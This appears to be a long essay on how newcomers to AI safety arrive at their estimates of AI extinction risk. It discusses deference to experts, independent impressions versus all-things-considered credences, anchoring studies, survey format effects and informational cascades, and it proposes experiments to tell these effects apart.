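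In the comments, Wei Dai, a long-standing LessWrong contributor, asked what had caused the deference. Dai had disagreed with several of Yudkowsky's strategic judgements at the time, and wondered whether others had deferred because they were young, dazzled by Yudkowsky's other achievements, taken in by a confident writing style, or paid by an organisation he had founded. Benson-Tilsen replied that people naturally want to defer, partly because it keeps them in step with their group, but that being paid had made him feel more obliged to think for himself. He also recalls telling dozens of newcomers between about 2016 and 2019 to stop trying so hard to defer. This is one person's memory, but it covers far more newcomers than any of the other accounts.

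A more recent post on the Effective Altruism Forum describes the same temptation from a newcomer's side. Its author had concluded that people such as Kokotajlo and Cotra were smarter, had better information and had spent thousands more hours on AI timelines. It seemed impossible to improve on their forecasts or to tell which forecaster was the most reliable. Half-jokingly, the author considered assigning each face of a die to a forecaster, rolling it, and planning a career around that person's timeline. The author ultimately rejected this idea, deciding that they had spent too much time reasoning about other people's opinions and too little learning about AI, and that they had discarded their own mind "for a bit".

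Other newcomers say that arguments persuaded them. One person taking an introductory AI safety course wrote on a personal blog that their p(doom) had risen from 10% to 50% as they thought through what would happen if somebody suddenly released an AI system with human-level abilities. Escalation had come to seem inevitable to them. They didn't mention any expert's number. But Benson-Tilsen had good reasons too, and a course also exposes newcomers to teachers and classmates who have their own estimates.

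All of these people chose to write about their thinking, which makes them unusual. Someone who absorbed a friend's 40% without noticing has nothing to report, and someone who formed an independent view uneventfully may see no reason to write about it. The accounts are good evidence that deference happens and of what it feels like, but they can't show how common it is. Benson-Tilsen was explaining a choice of research topic, and the dice post explains a view on timelines, so neither account is directly about p(doom).

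### A study that would settle it

An experiment could separate deference from anchoring and persuasion. Four groups would read the same case for AI risk, followed by someone's estimate. Two groups would be told that it came from a leading AI researcher, who put the risk at 6% in one version and 60% in the other. The other two would read the same two numbers from a stranger with no expertise. The experimenters wouldn't have to lie, since published estimates vary so much that they could find a real person for every version. They could then calculate how strongly each source pulled on the readers:

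pull = (average estimate after reading 60% − average estimate after reading 6%) / 54

Suppose the researcher's readers end up at 38% and 20%, a pull of one third, and the stranger's readers at 29% and 20%, a pull of one sixth. The stranger's pull would be mostly anchoring, and the extra one sixth in the researcher's pull would be deference. To measure persuasion, the experimenters could give another group the arguments without a number and compare its estimates with those of a group that read about something unrelated.

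If individual estimates have a standard deviation of 30 points, the experiment would need about 350 people in each of the four main groups to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference in pull at the usual 5% significance level. Asking everyone for an estimate beforehand and adjusting for it in the analysis might halve that number, but the experiment would still need far more people than the Harvard sample had.

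Researchers could use an introductory course to study how estimates change over months in a community, where newcomers repeatedly hear the same figures from people they like. An experiment with strangers wouldn't show this. On the first day, the researchers would ask several hundred participants for their estimates and whose figures they had already heard. They would record the discussion leaders' estimates, then randomly assign participants to leaders and give everyone the same reading. They would repeat the questions at the end of the course, after six months and after two years, and try hard to reach people who had dropped out, because those who found the arguments weak would be the most likely to leave.

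If participants drifted towards their own leader's number, the reading list couldn't explain it, although the leader's arguments in discussion might. Public changes of mind would help to distinguish copying a number from being persuaded by arguments. If people copy, then when a well-known forecaster announces a new figure without new arguments, participants who had named that forecaster as a source should move towards it, and the others should mostly stay where they were. The course would also need some leaders who think the risk is close to zero, because otherwise the researchers could find only borrowed high estimates.

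## Independent impressions and all-things-considered credences

Someone who suspects that part of their doom estimate is borrowed can keep both an independent impression and an all-things-considered credence, which also counts other people's opinions as evidence. A newcomer might say, "Judging by the arguments alone, I'd say 40%, but most researchers are much lower, so my overall estimate is 15%."

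### Where the distinction came from

On 12 April 2008, Rolf Nelson complained in a comment on Overcoming Bias, the group blog that preceded LessWrong, that people had no accepted term for "the opinion of each person, before they factored in the opinions of the others". The same day, in *Naming beliefs*, Finney (2008) asked the blog's readers to suggest one. Finney thought these opinions were arguably more useful to know than people's final beliefs, even for "majoritarians", who think people should follow the majority. A majority is not much of a guide if its members are already following the majority.

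Yudkowsky suggested the term "independent impression", according to the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki entry of that name. Others liked it, but readers also proposed "first impression" and "uncorrected impression", and they did not settle on one name. A year later, Anna Salamon and Steve Rayhawk proposed a stricter version on LessWrong, in which an impression could rest only on evidence the person had verified themselves.

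Few people used the distinction until 2017. That September, Katja Grace, who also runs the surveys of AI researchers, took it up in *Impression track records* (2017). In her example, a friend's project looks stupid to you, but several people who work on similar projects are excited about it. Your impression is that the project will fail, but your belief, meaning what you would bet on, may be that it will succeed. A month later, Lewis (2017) made the same distinction in *In defence of epistemic modesty*, using the terms "credence by my lights" and "credence all things considered". The usual definition today comes from a forum post, *Independent impressions* (Aird, 2021).

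### What an independent impression may include

Aird defines your independent impression as what you would believe about something if you ignored what other people believe about it and how trustworthy their judgement seems. You may use their reasons, as far as you know them, "but not the mere fact that they believe what they believe".

In forming an independent impression, a newcomer can count Yudkowsky's arguments that a superintelligence would be hard to control and MIRI's failure to solve the problem, but not the fact that he puts the probability of extinction above 95%. Likewise, they can use LeCun's reasons for thinking AI will stay under control but not his estimate of almost zero.

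An independent impression doesn't have to be an inside view. Someone can reason from past cases, by asking how often new technologies have caused disasters on this scale, without relying on anyone's opinion about AI. For this reason, one commenter on Lewis's essay suggested keeping three numbers: the output of your own model, your estimate after allowing for the model's likely mistakes, and your belief after hearing from other people. Aird's independent impression can include the allowance for mistakes, so it is closest to the second.

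### One newcomer, two numbers

Emma has just finished an introductory course on AI safety and wants to work out her p(doom). She starts with the arguments and splits the question into three parts. She thinks there is an 80% chance that somebody builds a superintelligence, a 40% chance that it then has dangerous goals that nobody corrects in time, and a 50% chance that this leads to a permanent disaster rather than a smaller one. Leaving aside other routes to doom, her independent impression is 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 16%.

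She looks at other people's estimates only after reaching her own, which is 16%. The median among AI researchers in the 2023 survey was 5%. They know far more about AI than she does, but many of them don't work on safety, so she gives their figure a weight of 0.6 and her own 0.4. Her all-things-considered credence is 0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 16%, or 9.4%. The weights are her own judgement, and a weighted average is only one way to combine opinions.

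The two numbers should respond to different kinds of news:

| What Emma learns | Independent impression | All-things-considered credence |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 16% | 9.4% |
| An argument for dangerous goals has a flaw, and she cuts the 40% to 20% | 8% | 6.2% |
| A new survey gives a median of 10%, with no reasons | 16% | 12.4% |

If a researcher explains why they think the risk is low and Emma finds the explanation convincing, both her independent impression and her all-things-considered credence should fall. The researcher's opinion then gives her less additional evidence, because she has already taken into account some of the reasons behind it.

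When somebody asks for her p(doom), Emma can give either number if she says which it is. Aird also encourages people to report their impressions when experts disagree with them. Claire Zabel, commenting on Lewis's essay, thought it best to state both numbers and worst to state only the one that includes other people's views, since listeners may then count the same opinions twice. People are often reluctant to state an impression that differs from their belief. Grace points out that they usually suspect the impression is wrong and expect to look worse for stating it.

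Grace would like people to keep track records of their impressions. Such records would show directly whose judgement to rely on, whereas a record of final beliefs mixes a person's own judgement with their skill at choosing whom to follow. Emma can't build a track record on extinction, but she could write down her impressions of what AI systems will be able to do next year and check them later.

Having two numbers can also confuse people. A reader of Lewis's essay worried that someone who reports one credence and acts on another will seem dishonest, or bad at living by their own beliefs. If Emma told her friends 16% but planned her life around 9%, they might reasonably wonder which she meant.

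### How independent can an impression be?

Even if one organisation chose everything on Emma's reading list, her 16% still meets Aird's definition of an independent impression, although it depends on that choice. If nine classmates with the same list also arrive at about 16%, the agreement among the ten is much weaker evidence than it would be if they had all read different things.

Emma can allow for this without deferring to anyone, because the one-sidedness of the list is a fact about her evidence. If she guesses that the best replies from the other side would lower her estimate by a third, she can cut it to about 11% before looking at anyone else's estimate. But she would be guessing how strong those arguments are without having read them, and it would be better to read some.

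She may also have borrowed her probability for one of the steps. Perhaps the 40% for dangerous goals was her course leader's figure, and on the arguments alone she would have said 10%. Her independent impression would then be 4%, and her estimate would be partly borrowed even though nobody ever told her a p(doom). She could never rule this out completely, because she would have to examine every premise, then the premises behind those, and so on.

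The economist Robin Hanson (2009), in *Comment on 'The ethic of hand-washing and community epistemic practice'*, raised a similar problem for Salamon and Rayhawk's version, which is that evidence can reach us through many intermediaries. He asked whether something he had recently looked up in an encyclopedia was an impression or a belief, and whether the answer was the same for somebody who vaguely remembered looking it up long ago. Nearly all of a newcomer's evidence about AI is second-hand. Emma has never trained a model, and she trusts that the experiments she has read about happened as described. If she could use only what she had verified herself, she would have almost no evidence.

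Aird's version lets her use such reports, but it can be hard to tell a report from an opinion. "This model deceived its testers" is a report, while "models like this are very hard to make honest" is partly somebody's judgement. It is therefore sensible to treat independence as a matter of degree and to mention the main claims one has taken on trust. For example, "16%, but the 40% in the middle is my course leader's" is more informative than "16%, and it's my own view".

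A number that Emma has already heard is even harder to set aside, because she can't check what she would have thought without it. One of Aird's readers wondered whether the independent and all-things-considered views would "bleed into each other", and another thought it hard to keep them separate for long. A commenter on *Impression track records* added that even a first estimate contains beliefs absorbed from other people on related questions. Someone whose own figure is 20% may also start a conversation at 40% because they expect a friend to say 60%.

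Emma's method gives her some protection, because she probably hadn't heard figures for the separate steps. But she can see the product of her estimates, and if she had 50% in mind from the beginning, she might adjust them until the product looked about right. Writing down an estimate before asking other people is a good habit, but it comes too late for anyone who has already seen a pessimistic claim such as the title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

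### Which number to act on

Aird's independent impression is that an unrecoverable dystopia may well be more likely than extinction and deserves more attention than it gets. Few people who have thought a lot about existential risk seem to agree, so Aird moves some way towards the prevailing view and bases research and career decisions on the resulting all-things-considered view. Emma has the same reason to use her 9.4%. If she thinks the researchers probably know something she doesn't, she would be ignoring their knowledge by planning around 16%.

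One reader of the post argued for acting on impressions instead. If everybody acts on roughly the same consensus, they may all prepare for the most likely scenario and neglect the others, while people who follow their own impressions will prepare for a wider range. People also understand their own views best. Somebody might take a job because a respected researcher's views seem to favour it, then learn from the researcher that those views, properly understood, make the job fairly useless. Finally, people tend to be more motivated when they can see for themselves why their work matters.

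Aird agreed about understanding and motivation, but disagreed that people should spread out by each following their own impression, because people's skills differ. Alice may think X is the most important problem while Bob thinks it is Y. If Alice is much better suited to Y, and they trust each other's judgement, both may prefer that Alice works on Y and Bob on X. Aird also thought a community could spread its efforts deliberately, without people ignoring each other's opinions.

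The AI safety researcher Richard Ngo makes the more radical objection that all-things-considered credences should very rarely guide decisions. In a 2023 exchange with the economist Philip Trammell, Ngo gave the example of someone who has a new plan that experts doubt and who trusts the experts' view and their own equally.

| | Chance that the plan works | Earnings if it works | Expected earnings |
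|---|---|---|---|
| Own view | 90% | $1,000 | $900 |
| Experts' view | 10% | $100 | $10 |
| Average | 50% | $550 | $455 |

Averaging the chances and the earnings separately, then multiplying the averages, gives 50% of $550, or $275. Calculating the expected earnings on each view and then averaging those gives $455. Ngo considers $455 the better answer. The $275 is too low because it ignores the correlation between the chance of success and the earnings, since the view on which the plan will probably work is also the one on which success pays well.

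Trammell replied that ordinary probabilities can already handle this. Suppose something is sticking out of the ground, and it is either a box of treasure or a huge boulder. You are more likely to succeed in digging it up if it is treasure, and only treasure is worth digging up. The expected value of digging is therefore

P(treasure) × P(success | treasure) × value of the treasure

and all of these probabilities can be all-things-considered ones. The same method works for Ngo's plan. If each view has a 50% chance of being right, the expected earnings are 0.5 × 0.9 × $1,000 + 0.5 × 0.1 × $100, which is $455. The 50% chance of success was correct all along. The mistake was the $550, because if the plan works, there is a 90% chance that the optimistic view was right. Average earnings given success are then $910, and half of that is $455.

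Trammell is right about the arithmetic, so the example shows that all-things-considered credences are easy to misuse, not that they are useless. Ngo also claimed that defying a consensus often raises the value of being right about as much as it raises the chance of being wrong. Another participant answered with the example of a pilot who tries a landing that 99% of pilots consider unreasonable. The pilot has little to gain even if the landing works.

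The averaging mistake can also make a plan look too good. Suppose a pessimist puts p(doom) at 95% and thinks more safety research would remove only 2% of the risk, while an optimist puts p(doom) at 5% and thinks research would remove 40% of it. The pessimist expects research to lower the risk by 1.9 percentage points, and the optimist expects it to lower the risk by 2 points. A newcomer who averages their answers to each question gets a risk of 50%, of which research removes 21%, or 10.5 points, more than five times the benefit that either of them expects. Someone who takes a doom estimate from one person and hopes about research from another can make the same mistake without calculating an average.

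Ngo (2022), in *Making decisions using multiple worldviews*, recommends deferring to other worldviews' advice instead of their credences. Emma would ask what a pessimist and an optimist would each advise, then look for a compromise between their plans. Each plan draws on one person's whole view, so she can't combine one person's risk estimate with another's hopes. But some plans are hard to reconcile. If one adviser tells her to leave her job for AI safety and the other tells her to stay, she still has to decide how much to trust each.

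### How modest to be

Lewis and Yudkowsky disagree about how far other people's opinions should move Emma from her 16%. Lewis defends a strong form of epistemic modesty, on which your own impression that something is true should count for no more than that of somebody equally reliable. Suppose Adam is 80% sure that a tree is an oak and Beatrice is 40% sure. They are equally good judges and have shared all their reasons. An outsider who knew only this would say 60%, and Lewis thinks Adam and Beatrice should too, since neither has a special reason to think the other made the mistake.

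An expert's view deserves more weight than a layperson's. Lewis compares a layperson's judgement to a sundial and an expert's to an atomic clock. Once you have read the clock, reading the sundial adds practically nothing. If the surveyed researchers are the right experts, Emma's weight of 0.4 on her own view is far too high, and her all-things-considered credence should be close to 5%.

Lewis still wants people to form impressions and argue for them, because otherwise nobody would discover the experts' mistakes. A reader of Lewis's essay simulated this problem with a crowd guessing a cow's weight one after another, each mixing their own observation with the average guess so far. Individual guesses were most accurate when the average counted for about 78% of each guess, but the more people deferred, the longer the crowd took to find the true weight. The simulation is unpublished, and its results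 depend on its assumptions.

Yudkowsky argued against modesty in November 2017, two weeks after Lewis's essay appeared. He thinks good reasoners use all their evidence, including what they know about their own training and past mistakes. Modesty, he argues, requires them to ignore most of this evidence and treat themselves as just another person who believes their methods are good, a group that includes every crackpot. He argues that the same logic implies you should think there is about a one in three chance that you are asleep, because dreamers also tend to think they are awake.

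He also asked why modest people don't believe in God, as most of the world does. Lewis accepts some of this and puts the probability of God's existence at roughly 10%. He doesn't go higher, partly because believers don't reach their belief independently and partly because better-informed people tend to be atheists.

Yudkowsky does defer to some people. He once spent about two months writing a script for teaching people to ignore sunk costs, against the advice of Salamon, who wanted to improvise a session and see what happened. He had expected his judgement to be better than hers, but the script failed, and he became much more hesitant to disagree with her. Seeing her be right when he was wrong was better evidence for deferring to her than a general rule about experts.

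In the comments, Lewis took Yudkowsky to be claiming that expert groups are often unreliable enough for a reasonable outsider to do better, and that outsiders can tell when this is so. Lewis doubted both claims, and thought the rationalist community around LessWrong had one big success, on AI, and little else to justify its confidence. Another commenter thought Yudkowsky's circle had a very strong record. They were judging much the same history, so the record is unlikely to settle the matter for a newcomer.

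Modesty doesn't give Emma a single figure either, because she first has to choose her experts. The superforecasters' median, for example, was far below the AI researchers' 5%. Lewis concedes that choosing between groups of experts can require a lot of one's own judgement about the subject. Where experts remain divided, he advises against holding any answer with much confidence. Emma could reasonably say "about 5%, but I wouldn't be surprised if the right figure were ten times higher or lower".

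Yudkowsky's case for trusting one's own reasoning gives little support to newcomers who adopt his 95%. He relies on years of practice and on having watched his own judgement succeed and fail. Someone who has read one book has neither, and if they take his number, they aren't trusting their own reasoning. Lewis complained that people in the rationalist and effective altruist communities were too ready to dismiss outside experts while deferring heavily to a few "thought leaders" of their own. A newcomer does this if they reject the researchers' 5% because people should think for themselves, then accept 95% because it is Yudkowsky's. A newcomer who dismisses every worried researcher as a victim of groupthink and says "practically zero" because LeCun does is doing the same thing.

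## Anchoring on the first number met

Anchoring happens when a number people saw earlier pulls a later estimate toward it, even if the number has little or no bearing on the question. Carla, the student who said 60% because 60 was already in her head, was anchoring. Psychologists have studied the effect for half a century, mostly with general knowledge questions, prices and prison sentences, and very little of this work concerns doom estimates.

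### The wheel experiment and its explanations

In the most famous demonstration, from Tversky and Kahneman's *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), people watched a wheel stop at either 10 or 65. They said whether African countries made up more or less than that percentage of the United Nations' members, then gave their own estimate. *What Stimuli Are Necessary for Anchoring Effects to Occur?* gives the median estimates as 25% after a 10 and 45% after a 65. The wheel had nothing to do with the United Nations, but a 55-point difference between its numbers produced a 20-point difference between the median estimates, a pull of about 0.36 points for each point of difference.

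In another experiment by Tversky and Kahneman, students had five seconds to estimate a product. The median estimate was 2,250 among those who saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 and 512 among those who saw the same numbers in ascending order. The right answer is 40,320. The students presumably multiplied the first few numbers and guessed the rest, so those who started with the large numbers guessed higher.

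Tversky and Kahneman thought people start from the anchor, adjust away from it and stop too soon. A newcomer who hears 95% may think that is too high, try 90% and 80%, and stop at 70% because it no longer seems absurd. Another who starts from LeCun's figure of below 0.01% may work upwards and stop at 1%. Beginners find a wide range of doom estimates plausible, so two who stop at opposite edges of it can end up far apart.

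However, *Anchoring in Numeric Judgments of Visual Stimuli* points out that some researchers looked for this kind of adjustment in the standard experiment and didn't find it. The main alternative explanation is selective accessibility, in which the anchor affects what people remember. In an example from *Anchoring Revisited*, someone has to say whether the average temperature in Germany is above or below 20°C. They first consider whether it could be 20°C and think of facts that fit, such as hot summer days. These facts are still fresh in their mind when they make their own estimate.

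A newcomer who wonders whether the risk could really be 95% may think of deceptive AI systems and companies racing each other, and not of reasons for optimism. This anchoring is easy to mistake for persuasion because the newcomer has real arguments for a high estimate and can explain them well. After hearing 1%, the same person would have thought of other arguments.

*Anchoring Revisited* lists two further explanations. People may assume that the questioner would only mention a sensible number, or a large number may bring other large numbers to mind. In support of the second idea, *What Stimuli Are Necessary for Anchoring Effects to Occur?* cites an experiment in which people gave higher estimates after seeing "7,300 m" than after seeing the same distance written as "7.3 km".

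### How well the effect has replicated

Anchoring has held up better than many famous findings in psychology. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 results, finds that people given a high anchor make estimates 0.825 standard deviations higher, on average, than people given a low one. The effect stays large after corrections for publication bias, the tendency of journals to favor positive results. If doom estimates have a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, an effect of this size would be a gap of about 25 points.

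Studies vary widely around that average, and the effect is weaker or absent in several situations, including when the anchor is random, when it measures something else, and when people see a number without comparing it with anything. Warnings and other attempts to correct the bias also seem to help. An earlier version of the paper, *50 Years of Anchoring*, adds that people who know more about the subject are less affected. It also reports a new study of 1,968 people that confirmed several of these patterns, but not that paying people for accuracy helps. *Anchoring in economics*, a meta-analysis of 53 studies on how much people would pay or accept for something, found only a moderate effect, smaller than in the early studies.

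A beginner who hears a p(doom) is in some ways easy to anchor, because they know little about the subject and the number is an answer to the same question they are trying to answer. If a podcast host says "Yudkowsky is above 95%, are you higher or lower?", the listener is in almost the same position as a participant in the standard anchoring experiment. But many people only see the figure in a headline as they scroll past, and the evidence that people anchor on numbers they see this way is weak.

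Knowledge doesn't make people immune either. *Anchoring effect*, a review chapter, describes a study in which trial judges with an average of more than 15 years' experience were influenced by the sentence the prosecutor demanded. But nobody can say which newcomers are most at risk. In *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable*, Röseler, Weber and colleagues base the conclusion in the title on more than 50,000 estimates. *Testing the Reliability of Anchoring Susceptibility Scores* tried four ways of scoring 78 people, and all four had very low or zero reliability, even though the group as a whole did anchor. So it is unwise to tell a particular person that their 70% is just an anchor.

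### An order test

An expert's doom estimate carries some information, unlike the number on a wheel, so a newcomer who moves towards it isn't necessarily making a mistake. One way to tell anchoring from reasonable updating is to change the order in which people hear the same numbers.

Suppose two newcomers start with an estimate of 20% and consider two experts equally reliable. One hears 90% from the first expert and then 5% from the second, while the other hears the 5% first. By the end they have the same evidence, so they should have the same estimate. If they give equal weight to their starting estimate and to each expert's, it should be (20 + 90 + 5) / 3, or about 38%.

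To get there one step at a time, they should move halfway towards the first number they hear but only a third of the way towards the second, because by then their estimate already combines two opinions. The table shows what happens if they move halfway towards the first number but a different distance towards the second.

| Move towards the second number | Hears 90%, then 5% | Hears 5%, then 90% |
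|---|---|---|
| A third of the way (equal weights) | 38% | 38% |
| A fifth of the way (anchored on the first) | 45% | 28% |
| Halfway (too much weight on the latest) | 30% | 51% |

The last row shows that people can also fail the test in the opposite direction. Someone who always moves their estimate halfway towards the latest one they hear will end up closest to the most recent podcast guest's figure, and the first number they heard will soon hardly matter.

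The test only works if nothing else differs. A person who hears 90% first might spend the next three months reading the blog of the expert who gave it, and know many more arguments for doom than for safety by the time they hear 5%. Their estimate could end up higher than the other newcomer's without their having weighed anything badly. Loyalty to the first expert would also produce a gap. Two people can also pass the test while still anchoring, if both numbers influence them equally and more than they should.

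### From 5% to 1 in 15 million

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament produced striking evidence that estimates of extinction risk depend on how the question is asked. The institute surveyed 912 college graduates online as a comparison group for its experts and superforecasters. The graduates' median probability of human extinction by 2100 was 5%, and for extinction caused by AI it was 2%.

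The institute then asked members of the same group again, but first gave them examples of known probabilities, such as a coin landing tails (1 in 2), death by lightning over a lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). Respondents also answered in the form "1 in X" instead of giving a percentage. The median estimate fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI.

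The first AI estimate is 600,000 times the second. Among 8 billion people, a 2% chance of extinction means 160 million expected deaths, while a 1 in 30 million chance means about 270. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, discussed the result with Rodriguez and Harris (2024) in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. He thought it should also make people hesitate to rely on the superforecasters' and experts' figures, since the public had given similar ones before seeing the examples.

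Anchoring on the examples is an obvious explanation, and some evidence directly supports it. When the institute removed the lowest examples from the list, several people chose the lowest one that remained. But as Karger points out, they might only have meant that the risk was very low. Someone who thinks extinction is about as unlikely as anything on the list will give a different number whenever the list changes, without changing their mind about extinction.

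The change from percentages to "1 in X" may also have mattered. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) reports that people generally find "1 in 20 people" more alarming than "5%". If so, a person who wants to express a small worry has to pick a lower probability in the "1 in X" format. But that research is about numbers people read, and they may respond differently when choosing their own. The institute changed the format and the examples together, so its survey can't separate their effects. A better experiment would also give some people the lightning example as a percentage, and others the "1 in X" format with only common events, such as rolling a five on a die.

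A third possibility is that many people use 5% to mean "small but possible". Percentages below 1% are rare in everyday life, so 5% can feel close to the bottom of the scale. Karger recalls an interviewer on a New York Times podcast asking Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, how likely AI was to cause human extinction. Khan said she had to be an optimist. When the interviewer asked whether that meant zero, she answered, in Karger's paraphrase, "Not zero. Maybe like 15%." A listener who borrowed that 15% as a careful forecast would end up with a more worrying view than Khan seems to have meant.

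Regression to the mean can't explain much of this result. Unusually high or low answers tend to be followed by more ordinary ones. That would pull the most extreme respondents back towards the middle, but wouldn't move the middle of the whole group by a factor of several hundred thousand.

The 1 in 30 million estimate isn't necessarily more accurate, since the examples may have lowered people's answers as unreasonably as percentages had kept them high. It's also unclear how far the result applies to experts. By the time of the 2024 interview, the institute hadn't repeated the exercise with its superforecasters or specialists. One of its employees expected a smaller effect on them, because most of the experts had already thought about the question and superforecasters are used to probabilities. A critic replied that a much smaller effect could still be enormous. If the new format lowered the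 AI experts' 3% median by a factor of only 1,000, the new median would be about 1 in 33,000.

Simpler changes of format matter too. An organiser of the AI Impacts poll suspected that people who clicked on a range gave lower estimates because the buttons included "under 1%" and "1–5%", which made low answers seem acceptable. The Harvard survey had only one option for everything under 5%, so an audience member who agreed with LeCun had to choose the same answer as one who thought the risk was 4%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* mentions the fixed ranges as one possible reason why the audience's estimates were so much higher than the AI researchers'.

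A newcomer can check their own number by converting it to another format. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* suggests giving the same probability in several formats, such as 5% and 5 in every 100. Someone who says 5% could also ask whether they think doom is almost as likely as flipping four heads in a row (1 in 16). If that seems far too high, they probably used 5% to mean "unlikely".

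### Four months of argument

If hearing a number always strongly shifted people's estimates, the tournament's main participants should have moved much closer together. *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* (Morris, 2023) reports that 89 superforecasters and 80 experts took part between June and October 2022. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how they worked through 59 questions, first alone and then online, with superforecasters and experts in separate groups. Later the two groups debated each other. Participants voted for the most useful comments and explanations, and the winners received cash prizes.

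The superforecasters' median for AI extinction by 2100 fell from 0.5% to 0.38%, and the AI experts' median fell from 6% to 3%. The gap shrank from 5.5 to 2.6 percentage points, but the experts' median was still about eight times the superforecasters', down from twelve times. Karger put little weight on this convergence because the participants had influenced each other, which makes the usual significance test unreliable, and because the experts might have been reacting to news about AI. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views.

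They suggest that participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already thought, which is easier when nobody will check the forecast for decades. The people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and they overestimated how worried others were. A simpler explanation is that many participants barely debated. About half of the experts dropped out, and one participant recalled that only about a third of their group joined the discussion. But in a later project, Karger's team brought together 22 people who were either very worried or very sceptical. They spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject and seemed to understand each other's arguments, but their views hardly converged.

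These people were not newcomers, so the result doesn't show that beginners would resist a number equally well. It suggests that a new figure has little effect on people who already have a settled view, which fits the finding that knowledge weakens anchoring. It doesn't show whether those views started with an anchor years earlier or with good arguments.

Some participants may have taken their figures from others. Karger describes exchanges in which an expert said their forecast was based on a book by the philosopher Toby Ord, and a superforecaster replied that this was one person's opinion, not evidence. The background material on AI listed seven earlier forecasts, four of them exactly 5%. One participant, whose own estimate was 22%, suspected that others treated Ord's 10% as the "doomer" position and were reluctant to go higher. Such an anchor would have held estimates down. However, the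 superforecasters had the same background material and their median was below 0.5%, so the listed numbers didn't determine everyone's answer.

### The experts' 5% as an anchor

Of the arguments in the AI Impacts poll, the one citing the experts' 5% did worst at raising estimates and seems to have lowered them. People may have anchored on the number or deferred to the experts.

But the sample is too small to be confident that estimates really fell. If the 500 people in the main round were divided evenly, about 45 read the argument about experts. Only 35% of all respondents changed their answers, which would be about 16 people in a group that size. Some of the changes were also odd. One respondent rated an argument 4 out of 5 for persuasiveness and then lowered their estimate from 26% to 0%. One such change would lower the average of a group of 45 by about 0.6 points, while the real arguments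 raised estimates by only about 1.3 points on average.

Regression to the mean may explain some of the individual changes, because a person who typed an unusually high number without much thought would probably type a lower one the second time. But this should have affected readers of all eleven arguments about equally. It could make the argument about experts look worst only if the people who read it happened to start with unusually high estimates.

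A commenter on the AI Impacts blog suggested that people at first overstate their p(doom), then move towards the experts' 5%. The commenter doubted that ordinary people would live as they do if they truly believed there was a one in nine chance of extinction. On this view, the experts' figure brought people's stated estimates closer to what they already believed.

People may instead have changed their answers because the argument called 5% "substantial", and they learned from this how experts use such numbers. Someone who had said 20% to mean "a serious risk" could switch to 5% and still mean the same thing.

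### What nobody has tested

No study has tested whether the first doom estimate newcomers hear affects their later estimate. In most anchoring experiments, people answer moments after seeing the anchor, whereas a newcomer may hear a number on a podcast in March and form an estimate in June, after hearing a dozen others. Someone who has just compared their view with a figure of 95% will probably give a higher answer than someone who has just considered 1%. It is much less certain that the difference would last through a few months of reading, and nobody knows how many points of a typical p(doom) come from anchoring.

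The order test would be easy to run as an experiment. Researchers could recruit people who have never heard a doom estimate and show each of them the same two real estimates from equally qualified experts, in random order. They would ask each person for their own estimate immediately and again after three months, and record what people had read in between. If those who saw the high figure first still gave higher estimates after three months, and had read much the same things as the others, that would directly support the claim that newcomers anchor on the first number they meet. If the gap had vanished, people who still hold a famous pessimist's figure years later must have some other reason for keeping it.

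## Copied estimates that look like agreement

In 2018, a user of the Effective Altruism Forum talked to more than a dozen people who expected AI to reach a certain milestone very soon. When asked why, they said that many smart people they trusted said so. The user then spoke to a couple of those smart people, who had heard it from other smart people and from Demis Hassabis of DeepMind. The milestone arrived about a year later, so trusting Hassabis worked in this case. But the apparent agreement among a dozen forecasters may have been a single forecast that they were all repeating.

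The user told this story in a comment on Clarke's *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* (2022). Clarke suspected that people in the community were treating each other's timelines as independent impressions, when nearly everything they knew came from the same ten or so people. Clarke thought p(doom) might have the same problem. In economists' models of how this happens, even people who reason perfectly can end up copying each other.

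### The cascade model

*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) describes people who decide one after another whether to adopt something. Each person has a private signal, which is evidence only they have seen and which may be misleading. They can see what everyone before them chose, but not why. An informational cascade starts when someone's best choice is to follow the others regardless of their own signal.

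Suppose the members of a reading group take turns saying whether AI is "dangerous" or "safe". Both answers are equally likely to begin with, and each member's own reading points to the right one two times in three. If the evidence is evenly balanced, they go with their own reading. (In the 1992 paper they flip a coin.)

Farah's reading points to danger, so she says "dangerous". George says the same. If his reading had pointed to safety, it would have cancelled out Farah's and he would have said "safe", so the others can tell that his evidence agrees with hers. Hana's reading points to safety. A signal that is right two times in three doubles the odds of whatever it supports, so for Hana the odds of danger are

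2 × 2 × ½ = 2, or 2 to 1, which is a probability of about 67%.

Hana should therefore say "dangerous", although her own reading suggests otherwise. She would also have said "dangerous" if her reading had agreed with Farah's and George's, so Ivan learns nothing from her answer. He and everyone after him are in the same position she was. When forty people have said "dangerous", the group still has the evidence of only two.

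Farah and George have a 1 in 9 chance (⅓ × ⅓) of both being wrong and a 4 in 9 chance of both being right. Otherwise their answers cancel out and Hana starts afresh. A cascade eventually begins, and one in five settles on the wrong answer. If George breaks ties with a coin flip, that share rises to about 29%, because he sometimes agrees with Farah by chance and Hana can't tell.

Members who copy are still more accurate than they would be alone, since their own reading is wrong one time in three. But copying keeps the group from combining what its members know. If 101 members had each written down what their own reading suggested, the majority would have been right more than 99.9% of the time.

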